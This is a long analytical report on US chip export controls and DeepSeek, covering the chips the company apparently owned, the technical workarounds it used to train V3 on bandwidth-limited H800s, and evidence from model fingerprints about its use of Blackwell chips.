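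Some methods may also help a company more if it has more chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. If this pattern continues, a discovery that every company shares would widen the gap between those with more chips and those with fewer. But V3's pretraining used about three million times as many operations as the paper's largest experiment, which used about 10^18, so the pattern may not hold for models of that size.

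### When more chips are not enough

Pilz and colleagues' argument assumes that a better model is always worth having. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a company with more chips gains almost nothing by improving on that. When a task has a ceiling like this, companies with fewer chips catch up. Even without a ceiling, returns may diminish so quickly that the leader's extra performance has little practical value.

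It also assumes that everyone has equal access to new methods, which is rarely true. DeepSeek published its techniques while American laboratories kept theirs secret, which favoured the side with more chips. Releasing a model's parameters, as DeepSeek did, has the opposite effect, because anyone can then use the model without training one.

The most serious exception is a danger that arises once models reach a fixed level of ability. If a model at that level could help someone design a biological weapon, a better American model would do little to reduce the danger. Chip controls could delay others from reaching that level, but falling costs would eventually let them get there. Pilz and colleagues think that a leader could use the delay to build defences, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models. They are less hopeful about biology,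 where even a very good model might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one had helped to design.

Some dangerous systems may need so little compute that chip controls would not even delay them. Pilz and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about 10^20 operations. At the average speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, a single H800 could perform that many in three and a half days.

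How much an efficiency gain weakens the controls depends on what they are for. If the aim is to keep a large lead, as Jake Sullivan put it, much of the case for them still holds when training gets cheaper, but each gain makes them less effective at denying China a particular military ability. Heim and Huang accept that AI capabilities "will inevitably diffuse" and want governments to prepare defences as well as restrict chips. They also distinguish between uses that need one copy of a model and uses that need many. A shortage of chips would do little to stop one person from misusing a capable model, but it could seriously hinder a government that wanted to run one for mass surveillance.

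## Which chips DeepSeek owned

DeepSeek has publicly described about 12,000 of its chips: a cluster of 10,000 A100s and the 2,048 H800s it used to train V3. Claims about any others are based on outside estimates, statements by unnamed officials and, since November 2026, numerical traces in the published models. Whether DeepSeek bought the chips legally matters because a model trained on legally purchased chips cannot show that a ban failed.

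### The A100 cluster

DeepSeek's oldest chips are the best documented. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes a cluster of about 1,250 servers with eight A100s each. The cluster dates from 2021, before the United States restricted the A100 in August 2022. The paper is the company's own account, since its authors work at DeepSeek, but it also covers the network layout, the power each server draws and a year of hardware failures, and that much detail would be hard to invent. SemiAnalysis likewise dates the purchase of 10,000 A100s to 2021 and attributes it to High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent hedge fund.

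To save money, DeepSeek's engineers chose a version of the A100 that plugs into an ordinary server slot. It ran at 83% of the speed of the A100s in Nvidia's own servers, and each server cost 60% as much. The chips exchanged data more slowly, so the engineers wrote their own communication software to compensate. They were therefore working around slow links before any export rule made this necessary, which weakens the claim that DeepSeek became efficient because of the controls.

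DeepSeek's A100s had enough raw computing speed to train V3, but they were less suited to the job than its H800s. An and colleagues measured 220 trillion operations per second on each A100, which comes to 2.2 × 10^18 for 10,000 chips. The peak for 2,048 H800s is about 2.0 × 10^18 with 16-bit numbers. However, the eight chips in an A100 server shared one link to the rest of the cluster, and V3's experts generate heavy traffic between servers. The A100 also lacks the 8-bit number format that V3 uses for much of its arithmetic. DeepSeek did use A100s for smaller experiments, including trial runs for R1.

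### The H800s

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, and DeepSeek later said that it had used 512 H800s for R1. Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until October 2023. DeepSeek would have had an obvious reason to claim it used H800s even if it had used banned chips, so its statements alone do not prove which chips it used.

DeepSeek's claim that it used H800s gets some support from a critic, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China. In January 2026 he wrote that Nvidia had helped DeepSeek get more out of its H800s, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). Moolenaar had no reason to play down the use of banned chips. But Nvidia's staff may have copied the chip type from DeepSeek's report, as they probably did with the GPU-hours he quotes.

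V3's design also fits the H800. DeepSeek's engineers gave up part of each chip's computing power to manage traffic over slow links, which would have made much less sense on H100s. The NVLink speed in their report, 160 gigabytes a second, is well under half that of an H100. This is good evidence about which chips DeepSeek planned to use for V3's final training run, but it does not show which chips the company used for experiments.

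### What a finished model reveals about its hardware

An H100 and an H800 do the same arithmetic. The H100's faster links shorten training but leave no obvious mark on the finished model, which is a file of numbers. For this reason, the University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) could neither confirm nor refute DeepSeek's account. The study found no technical evidence that DeepSeek had got around the controls, and it calculated that DeepSeek's methods could achieve the reported efficiency on 2,048 H800s.

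A more direct test would be to buy H800s, recreate DeepSeek's low-level code and see whether training sped up about 45-fold, as claimed. This would be slow and expensive, according to the study. Even a successful test would show that H800s were sufficient but not that DeepSeek had used them. The study suggests looking instead for indirect signs of banned chips, such as power consumption, materials and staffing.

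Researchers have since found a way to identify the family of chips, though not the exact chip model. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published the method on 12 November 2026 in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. The method uses the random-looking values that fill an AI model before training begins. Software generates these values from a number called a seed, and the chip divides the work among many parallel threads.

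The number of threads depends on the chip. An H800 has 132 processing units with 2,048 threads each, or 270,336 in total. In simplified form, its first thread fills position 1 in the list of values, then position 270,337, and so on. One type of Blackwell chip has 148 units and 303,104 threads, so its first thread fills position 1 and then position 303,105. The same seed therefore produces a different arrangement on each family of chips.

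*What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) explains that training changes most of these values but leaves a few almost intact, such as those for words that never appeared in the training data. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for the one that best matched the surviving values. Developers had disclosed the hardware for 24 of the models he tested, and the method gave the right answer for all 24.

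V3 matches a chip with 132 processing units. This rules out the A100 and the H20, which have fewer, but not the H800, H100 or H200, which all have 132. The match is consistent with DeepSeek's account that it used H800s, but it would be equally consistent with H100s.

### How 50,000 Hopper chips became 50,000 H100s

In November 2024 Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, wrote on social media that DeepSeek had "over 50k Hopper GPUs". In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and could not talk about them because of the export controls. Ben Thompson of Stratechery guessed that Wang's figure came from Patel's post and pointed out that H800s are Hopper chips too. Heim and Huang wrote that same January that DeepSeek "reportedly maintains a 50,000 H800 cluster".

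The difference matters because 50,000 H100s would have been proof of an enormous breach of the controls, while DeepSeek could have bought 50,000 H800s legally. SemiAnalysis corrected the H100 version on 31 January 2025. It estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, which leaves about 30,000 H20s. It also mentioned "orders for many more" H20s, so some of the 30,000 may not have arrived yet.

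The H20 is much slower than the others, so a simple count of chips is misleading. The table converts each type into the number of H100s with the same peak computing speed.

| Chip | SemiAnalysis's estimate | Equivalent in H100s | Sales to China without a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | About 3,200 | Legal until August 2022 |
| H800 | About 10,000 | About 10,000 | Legal until October 2023 |
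| H20 | About 30,000 | About 4,500 | Legal until April 2025 |
| H100 | About 10,000 | About 10,000 | Never legal |

The 50,000 Hopper chips have about the same combined computing speed as 24,500 H100s, roughly half the number Wang gave. With the A100s included, almost two-thirds of DeepSeek's estimated computing speed came from types of chip that Nvidia could once sell freely to China.

SemiAnalysis doesn't publish the evidence behind its count of DeepSeek's chips. Even its more cautious claim, that DeepSeek has spent well over $500 million on hardware, implies many more chips than V3's final training run needed, though High-Flyer uses some of them for trading.

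The 10,000 H100s are the only chips in the estimate that Nvidia could never sell to China without a licence. SemiAnalysis says DeepSeek has "access to" them and that its chips are in more than one location. Some of the H100s could have been in data centres outside China, where DeepSeek could have used them without smuggling. Heim and Huang note that DeepSeek could also rent chips from foreign cloud companies, which the controls did not prevent.

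### Claims about banned chips in 2025

Nvidia said in January 2025 that DeepSeek had used computing power that fully complied with the export controls. Nvidia knows what it sells to its direct customers but not necessarily where the chips end up. Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to ChinaTechNews' *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), but he has since told the Senate that he believes smuggling takes place. Nvidia's statement is therefore weak evidence about whether DeepSeek obtained chips from resellers.

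The evidence that DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips was also weak at first. In February 2025 prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, and local media linked the case to DeepSeek. The charges concerned false statements to the servers' suppliers and did not establish that any of the servers had reached DeepSeek.

In April the House Select Committee on the CCP wrote that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of chips under US restrictions. By then those restrictions covered the A100, the H800 and, since the previous week, the H20. DeepSeek could have bought tens of thousands of these chips while they were still legal, so the committee's statement doesn't imply that the company broke any rule.

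In June, an unnamed senior US official made a more specific accusation, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s and had tried to get around the controls, but would not say whether the attempt had succeeded. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. Both accounts could be partly right, since DeepSeek could have trained V3 on H800s and used H100s for other work. Neither the official nor Nvidia published evidence that an outsider could check.

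### Blackwell chips and V4

By December 2025 the accusations had moved on to Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, which Nvidia has never had permission to sell to China. The technology news site The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwells to develop its next model, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such smuggling, which "seems far-fetched", and DeepSeek did not respond, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026).

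In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official supported the main claim, saying that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Blackwells, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official declined to say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek again did not respond. The Chinese embassy objected to the "expansive use of export controls" in general, but the reply Reuters quoted neither confirmed nor denied the claim.

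The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of American chips from the model, and said it planned to say it had used Huawei's, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 in two sizes, Flash and Pro. Unemployment Labs found that the starting values of both match Blackwell chips, so if DeepSeek did try to remove such signs, it missed at least one.

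The evidence is strongest for V4-Flash. DePue ran the same procedure on a physical Blackwell chip and exactly reproduced 445 complete rows of the model's numbers, while an H100 did not, according to *DeepSeek Blackwell Claim* (Jones, 2026). The only known alternative is an AMD chip set up in an unusual way, and US rules restrict that chip too. According to Owen, DePue ruled it out for V4-Flash by finding 377 values where Nvidia and AMD chips would give slightly different results for one calculation. The model matched Nvidia's result in 363 of them and AMD's in none. DePue could not rule out AMD in the same way for V4-Pro, but he considers it very unlikely because DeepSeek would have had to set up a whole cluster in that unusual way.

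The official's claim about the type of chip therefore has technical support, which anyone can check because DePue has published his code. The claim about Inner Mongolia has no such support, since the starting values would look the same if DeepSeek had rented Blackwells abroad, which can be legal. The values also show only which chips DeepSeek used to set the model up, and it could have trained the model on others. Switching chips this way would be odd for a large model, but DePue says his findings support the claim that DeepSeek trained on Blackwells without proving it.

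DePue estimates that training V4-Pro would have taken 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells over two to three months, with a possible range of 750 to 6,000. V4-Flash would have needed about half as many. He divides the total computation by the chips' speed, assuming they run at 35% of their peak. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. At his price of about $70,000 a chip, the V4-Pro cluster would have cost $140 million to $175 million to buy.

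Chips do reach China illegally in large numbers, but this is little evidence about DeepSeek in particular. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through other Asian countries to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth only about $13.4 million, but the group says the true volume is almost certainly higher. SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a far larger estimate, that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. This estimate is based partly on private sources and partly on trade statistics that also include ordinary servers.

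### What the chips imply for the three readings

DeepSeek's chips fall into four groups, counting any it may have rented as a separate group. Each group would support a different conclusion about the export controls.

| How DeepSeek got the chips | The controls are futile or self-defeating | The controls work with a delay | The controls are badly drawn and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought before any controls (A100s) | Little support, because no rule applied | Support, because old stock outlasts a ban | Little support, because no rule applied |
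| Bought legally, banned later (H800s and H20s) | Weak support, because the rules allowed the sales | Support, if later models suffer as these chips age | Strong support |
| Smuggled (possibly some H100s and Blackwells) | Support for "futile", but not for the idea that China can manage without American chips | Damaging, because this view depends on enforcement | Strong support for better enforcement |
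| Rented abroad (possibly some H100s and Blackwells) | Some support, because the ban did not stop DeepSeek from using the chips | Damaging, unless the rules also cover renting | Support, because the rules left a gap |

The evidence for V3 and R1 points to the second row. DeepSeek says it trained both on H800s, V3's design fits that chip, and the traces in the model are consistent with it. Even if DeepSeek also had 10,000 H100s, no published evidence shows that it used them to train either model. The H100s could still have helped indirectly by providing more computing power for experiments, which probably used more of it than the final training run. If so, more chips got past the controls in 2024 than DeepSeek's account implies. But as Gregory Allen argued, the two models are mainly evidence about the October 2022 rule, which allowed the export of H800s.

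V4 is harder to reconcile with the view that the controls work with a delay. Dario Amodei expected the gap in chips between DeepSeek and the major American companies to widen with the next generation of clusters. The gap may have widened, since a few thousand Blackwells is small by American standards. But he also doubted that anyone could smuggle a million chips. If each chip draws about two kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts would power about 750,000 chips. If the estimate is right, that is close enough to a million to cast doubt on his argument.

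V4 also weakens Jensen Huang's claim that China would manage just as well without Nvidia. DeepSeek apparently went to some expense, and perhaps took a legal risk, to use Nvidia's newest chips when Huawei's were available. DePue also found Blackwell traces in recent models from three other Chinese companies, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. But the newest models he could test from Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Hopper chips, two years after Nvidia's American customers began receiving Blackwells.

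## What training on the H800 showed about limits on chip-to-chip bandwidth

Nvidia could sell the H800 in China only because the chip exchanged data slowly with other chips. V3's training run therefore tested an assumption behind the October 2022 rule, that slow links would make a chip much less useful for training large models even if it computed at full speed.

### The 600-gigabyte test

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence only for chips that reached both a computing limit and a bandwidth limit. The computing limit was a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number processed. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers reaches that score. The bandwidth limit was 600 gigabytes per second of data exchanged with other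 chips, totalled across all links in both directions, excluding memory.

The rule restricted a chip only if it reached the limits on both computing speed and chip-to-chip bandwidth, as a senior Commerce official confirmed at a briefing six days after the rule came out. Kendler (2022) said in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* that the restrictions applied only to very powerful chips that were "also capable of very rapidly sending information to other chips". *Explaining all the US semiconductor export controls* describes the two limits as alternatives, but in that case the H800 would have been restricted for its computing speed alone.

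Officials seem to have set both limits to cover the A100, which scores 4,992 and exchanges 600 gigabytes per second over NVLink. Nvidia cut the transfer rate to 400 gigabytes per second for the A800 (AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*). The rule also covered chips that a buyer could reprogram to run faster links, so a software lock would not have been enough. Nvidia said the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit (eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*).

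For the H800, Nvidia cut NVLink bandwidth from the H100's 900 gigabytes per second to 400 but kept the main computing speed the same. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers and its founder, reports that Nvidia also reduced the chip's speed with 64-bit numbers. Scientific simulations need 64-bit numbers, but AI training hardly uses them. The 2022 rule had a separate test for supercomputers, based on 64-bit speed, which may explain this second cut.

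The idea behind the link limit was reasonable, because large training runs depend on constant traffic between chips, so slow links should hinder them without affecting most other buyers. When the H800 appeared, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Gimps H100 Hopper GPU to Sell as H800 to China* also predicted that slower transfers would lengthen training.

### How DeepSeek trained around the slow links

NVLink's 400 gigabytes per second is the total for both directions, or 200 each way, of which DeepSeek could use about 160 in practice. InfiniBand, the network between servers, carries 50 gigabytes per second each way for each chip.

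DeepSeek's first decision was to avoid tensor parallelism, a common way to train models that are too big for one chip. It splits each layer's calculations among several chips, usually the eight in a server. Each chip computes part of the result, and all eight must combine their parts before the next calculation can start. A rough estimate shows why this suited the H800 badly. Each chip would have had to send about 6 megabytes for every token of training text. At 160 gigabytes per second that takes 38 microseconds, on top of about 78 microseconds of computing, so training would have taken half as long again. On H100s the delay would have been about 17 microseconds. (The estimate assumes 400 trillion operations per second per chip, close to what DeepSeek measured, and no overlap between sending and computing.)

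DeepSeek instead divided V3's 61 layers into 16 consecutive stages and kept each expert whole on one chip. Each layer has 256 experts to choose from, spread over 64 chips in eight servers. To fit everything into memory without tensor parallelism, the engineers discarded some intermediate results and recalculated them when needed. They also moved a running average of the parameters to the servers' ordinary memory.

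This arrangement needs little communication within a layer except to send tokens to their experts and back. A token's eight experts could otherwise be spread across eight servers, so DeepSeek limited the router to four servers per token. The router picks the four servers whose best experts suit the token most, then chooses the eight experts from those servers.

The engineers also avoided sending the same data to a server twice over InfiniBand. If several of a token's experts are in one server, the token is sent there once, and the receiving chip forwards it over NVLink to the chips that hold the experts. Sending eight separate copies, one for each expert, would take eight units of InfiniBand time. With forwarding, experts chosen at random would be in about five servers on average, so the time would fall to about five units. Limiting each token to four servers lowers it to at most four.

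DeepSeek reduced the traffic further by sending tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. It returns the results as 16-bit numbers to protect accuracy, so the round trip carries a quarter less data. The team also tried a logarithmic format that kept more precision in the same space, but dropped it because converting the data could add 50 to 100% to the communication work.

Even after these savings, communication between servers took about as long as computation, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. DeepSeek developed DualPipe, a schedule that lets chips do both at once. It pairs a batch of text in the forward pass (making predictions) with another in the backward pass (working out how to adjust the parameters), so that a chip can compute for one batch while the other's data is travelling.

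Suppose a training step needs 10 seconds of computing and 10 seconds of communication:

- without overlap, time = computing + communication = 20 seconds
- with full overlap, time = the longer of the two = 10 seconds

If computing and communication each take 10 seconds, doubling the link speed cuts the total from 20 seconds to 15 for a company that does one after the other. A company that fully overlaps them takes 10 seconds at either speed. A limit on link speed therefore slows only companies that do not overlap the two tasks, as long as communication takes no longer than computing.

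DeepSeek reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for traffic between chips. These units receive data from InfiniBand, forward it over NVLink and add up the experts' results. With DeepSeek's low-level code, 20 units are enough to use the full bandwidth of both networks.

### What the workaround cost

Twenty of 132 units is about 15% of the chip. If computing speed depends only on the number of units, the remaining 112 take about 18% longer to do the same work as all 132. With all 132 units computing, V3's pretraining would have taken about 400,000 fewer GPU-hours and cost about $0.8 million less at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

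That estimate may overstate the export rule's effect on DeepSeek. Training on H100s also uses some processing units for communication, and Nvidia's standard H100 servers have InfiniBand links of the same speed, so the traffic between servers that DualPipe hides would have been a problem on H100s too. DeepSeek's design also left some NVLink capacity unused. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report says that each token could have gone to as many as 13 experts without adding communication time, but V3 uses eight. By that reckoning, the government would have had to cut NVLink's speed to about 250 gigabytes per second, more than a third below the H800's, to slow training of this design.

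In other ways the estimate is too low. It leaves out the recalculated results, any loss of quality from restricting the choice of experts, and the engineers' time, which DeepSeek does not report. It also leaves out the time when some stages of the model had no work, which Zhao and colleagues measured at about 2 seconds of each 20-second training step. Any model split into stages has some of this idle time, and DualPipe reduces it, but tensor parallelism over fast links might have allowed fewer stages and so less idle time.

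DeepSeek got only about as much computation out of each GPU-hour as Meta did with Llama 3.1 405B, even though Meta trained with 16-bit numbers and DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers, which chips can process faster. DeepSeek evidently lost much of that extra speed. The H800's slow links may be part of the reason, though mixture-of-experts models like V3 are harder to run efficiently on any chip.

DeepSeek has since released DualPipe and its communication software, so other owners of H800s can avoid repeating most of the engineering work. But every training run still loses the processing units set aside for communication.

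A limit on the number of chips may have mattered more to DeepSeek than the limit on the links between them. Its engineers found a way to cope with slow links. But Zhao and colleagues write that "due to policy and regulatory constraints" they deployed just over 2,000 chips, although their network design could connect 16,384. They don't say which rules they mean. The October 2023 ban on new H800 sales and the restriction on supercomputers are both possibilities.

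### The tests that replaced it

The US government dropped the limit on chip-to-chip bandwidth more than a year before V3 came out. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explained that some chips not covered by the first rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* says the bandwidth criterion had "proven too easy to game". V3's training on the H800 later confirmed this judgement.

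The 2023 rule uses two formulas:

total processing performance = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second × bits per number

performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The formula multiplies by 2 because each multiply-and-add counts as two operations. The H800 scores about 15,800, and dividing that by its area of 814 square millimetres gives a density of about 19. Both figures are far above the main limits, which are 4,800 for the score and 5.92 for the density.

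| Chip | Computing score | NVLink speed (gigabytes per second) | Licence needed under the 2022 test? | Under the 2023 test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The 2023 rule also had a lower tier for weaker data-centre chips, which companies could export to China if they notified the government and it raised no objection within 25 days. A chip fell into this tier if it had a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 has a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it narrowly missed both sets of criteria. Because link speed no longer counted, Nvidia could give it the H100's full 900 gigabytes per second.

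A limit on computing is harder to get around than a limit on links. A chip can send data while it computes, but it has no idle time in which to make up for slower computing. A company using H20s, whose computing power Nvidia reduced, must use more chips, wait longer or find a method that needs less computation. DeepSeek's mixture of experts is such a method, but companies with unrestricted chips can use it too.

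Later rules paid more attention to memory. In January 2026 the government agreed to consider applications to sell China chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, a Hopper chip with more and faster memory than the H100. Applicants must state the chip's processing performance, the speed and capacity of its memory, the speed of its links and its peak power use, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). An independent laboratory in the United States must check the figures. Applicants must therefore report link speed again, but as one of several measures, so an exporter can no longer satisfy the government by weakening one feature.

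Engineers can work around limits on memory too. V3's compressed attention cache uses about 70 kilobytes for each token of a conversation, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B and 328 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. A conversation of 100,000 tokens takes about 7 gigabytes with V3 and 52 with Llama, so a chip with little memory can hold several such conversations with V3 and perhaps one with Llama.

### Whether the lesson applies to other models

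DeepSeek's papers describe one mixture-of-experts model. Limiting each token to four servers and forwarding tokens would not help a conventional model, which has no separate experts to send tokens to. Overlapping communication with computation applies more generally, and DeepSeek says DualPipe has advantages even when traffic is light.

A conventional model may lose less training speed to slow NVLink, because it requires far more computing per token. For Llama 3.1 405B with tensor parallelism, the same rough estimate gives about 0.18 milliseconds for sending data and 0.77 for computing on H800s. On H100s, sending would take about 0.08 milliseconds. If sending and computing didn't overlap, the H800s would be around 12% slower. The 2022 limit would therefore have been only a minor problem for a company training a conventional model of that size, even if it made no special effort to work around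 it.

It is less clear whether the lesson holds for much larger clusters. DeepSeek argues in its technical report that the overlap would still work for bigger models as long as the ratio of computation to communication stayed the same. But the company demonstrated the overlap on 2,048 chips, and some supporters of the controls expect them to matter only at 100,000 or more. With so many chips, failures are more frequent and the network has more layers, which adds delay. V3's training provides no evidence about how H800s would perform at that scale.

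Running a model is a different matter again. When V3 answers a user, it must finish one token before it can start the next, so fast communication shortens the wait directly. Zhao and colleagues calculate a theoretical top speed for chips that each hold one expert, process 32 tokens at a time and exchange data over InfiniBand. For each layer, one round trip to the experts takes:

(1 + 2) bytes × 32 tokens × 9 experts × 7,000 values ÷ 50 gigabytes per second ≈ 121 microseconds

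The nine experts are the eight that the router chooses and one that every token uses. Two batches take turns, so each layer needs two such exchanges. Over 61 layers, the exchanges take 14.8 milliseconds per token, which works out to 67 tokens per second. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which joins 72 Blackwell chips at 900 gigabytes per second each way, could in theory reach about 1,200. A 10,000-token answer, which is not unusual for a reasoning model, would take two and a half minutes at 67 tokens per second and eight seconds at 1,200.

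Real systems are slower than either figure, and a company can still serve many users at once on slow links. But reinforcement learning also depends on generating large numbers of answers quickly, as in R1's training, so limits on link speed may matter more now than in 2022, when pretraining used most of a model's computing. In this calculation, H100s connected by InfiniBand would have the same ceiling of 67 tokens per second, so China's disadvantage here comes from the ban on Blackwell systems, not from the H800's lower chip-to-chip bandwidth.

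### What DeepSeek's engineers asked chipmakers for

Both papers include requests to hardware companies. The most prominent is for a separate processor to handle communication, which would free the 20 units for computing. The engineers also want a single network to replace NVLink and InfiniBand, so that a program can send data to any chip in the same way. They would like the network itself to copy a token to several experts and add up their results.

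DeepSeek also requested changes to how chips do arithmetic. When an H800 multiplies 8-bit numbers, it keeps only about 14 bits of precision as it adds up the products. In one of DeepSeek's tests, this caused errors of nearly 2%. The engineers worked around this by regularly moving partial sums to another part of the chip that adds more precisely, but the moves take extra time. They want future chips to keep more precision and to rescale small blocks of numbers without moving them.

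An unrestricted H100 would have met almost none of the DeepSeek engineers' requests, since it handles communication and 8-bit sums in the same way as the H800. Their requests mostly concerned shortcomings of the whole Hopper generation. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rescale small blocks of numbers directly, and the NVL72 provides the kind of large, fast network the engineers wanted, but US rules kept both out of China.

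## What heads of Chinese AI laboratories said about their need for chips

In July 2024, five months before DeepSeek released V3, the Chinese business outlet Waves asked Liang Wenfeng whether he planned to raise money from investors. He said he had no such plans for the time being. Money had "never been the problem for us", he said, and the problem was "bans on shipments of advanced chips", according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*.

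This remark is more credible than most later statements because Liang made it to Chinese readers before DeepSeek became a symbol of China's progress, and while he was turning investors away.

In the same interview, Liang estimated how much more computing power Chinese companies needed than the best foreign ones to get the same result. He thought they might need twice as much because of weaker model designs and training methods, and twice as much again because they got less out of their data:

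2 (design and training) × 2 (data) = 4 times the compute

He didn't blame the controls for either factor. Both depend on how well engineers use their chips, so a company can improve on both without buying more. V3's low cost suggests that DeepSeek had closed much of this gap by the end of the year. But inefficiency makes a chip shortage worse. A company that needs four times as much computing to train the same model, and has half as many chips, takes eight times as long.

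Liang also named limits other than chips. He told Waves that capital was not the obstacle to innovation, and that Chinese companies lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people. He also said that anyone at DeepSeek could use the training cluster without approval. The company therefore probably had enough chips for everyday experiments, and the bans more likely limited its plans for larger models.

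### What DeepSeek admitted about V3.2 and V4

DeepSeek was more specific in its December 2025 paper, *DeepSeek-V3.2*. The company wrote that its new model knew less about the world than leading closed models such as Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, "due to fewer total training FLOPs" (computing operations). It planned to fix this by using more compute in pretraining.

The paper lists two other weaknesses. V3.2 usually had to write more than Gemini to reach the same quality, and it was worse at complex tasks. The researchers did not attribute either weakness to a lack of compute, and for complex tasks they proposed improving the base model and the later training. But longer answers make a chip shortage worse, because every extra word takes computing time when the model serves users.

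A technical paper is a better source than a speech because other researchers can test the model's knowledge for themselves. They can't as easily test whether a gap in that knowledge comes from using less compute, and blaming compute is more flattering to a laboratory than blaming its research. The paper also does not explain whether DeepSeek used less compute because of the export controls, its budget or its own choice.

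When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it said in a footnote to the announcement that "constraints on high-end compute" were limiting how many requests the larger version, V4-Pro, could handle, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*. DeepSeek expected to cut the price sharply once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems shipped in volume later that year. Gizchina's *DeepSeek V4 Is Here* (2026) also reported that capacity was very limited.

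DeepSeek had already trained V4-Pro, so the footnote is evidence that it was short of chips to serve users, not to train models. The evidence is fairly strong, because a company gains little by telling customers that it can't serve them properly. The footnote also advertised Huawei's coming products, but DeepSeek could have done that without admitting to a shortage.

By then money had become a problem too, although Liang had said less than two years earlier that it was never the problem. The Chinese news outlet 36Kr, quoted by ChinaTalk, reported that DeepSeek had put off training a model to generate images and other media mainly because it was short of computing power and cash. Insiders told 36Kr that the company wanted outside investment to train larger models and keep its researchers.

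### Liang's meeting with investors

In late May 2026 DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round, worth more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Minutes of a meeting between Liang and investors leaked in July. When Zhang described their contents in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, neither Liang nor the company had confirmed them. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused a further funding round, which suggests that at least some of the material is genuine.

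According to the minutes, Liang said that "all the differences we see in talent, model capabilities, and applications" came from differences in computing power. He said China was short of computing power because it could not freely buy advanced chips and because it invested less money in AI than the United States did.

Liang reportedly said that the largest models had about 800 billion active parameters, and that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train one even if it spent all its new funding on compute. V3 had 37 billion. By a rough estimate, pretraining a model with 800 billion at V3's efficiency and on the same amount of text would take about 58 million GPU-hours, or $115 million at $2 an hour. With 20 times as much text, it would cost about $2.3 billion, less than a third of what DeepSeek had raised. Liang's claim looks exaggerated if he meant only the final training run, but he may have been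 including the price of buying chips, or years of experiments.

Liang's count of DeepSeek's chips also raises doubts. According to the minutes, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most delivered in the previous two months. If that means H100s, it had fewer than 10,000 before then. SemiAnalysis's estimate for early 2025 works out to about 24,500, more than twice as many. SemiAnalysis may have overestimated, or Liang may have left out rented chips and those his hedge fund used. He also had a reason to give a low number, because having fewer chips made DeepSeek's models look more impressive.

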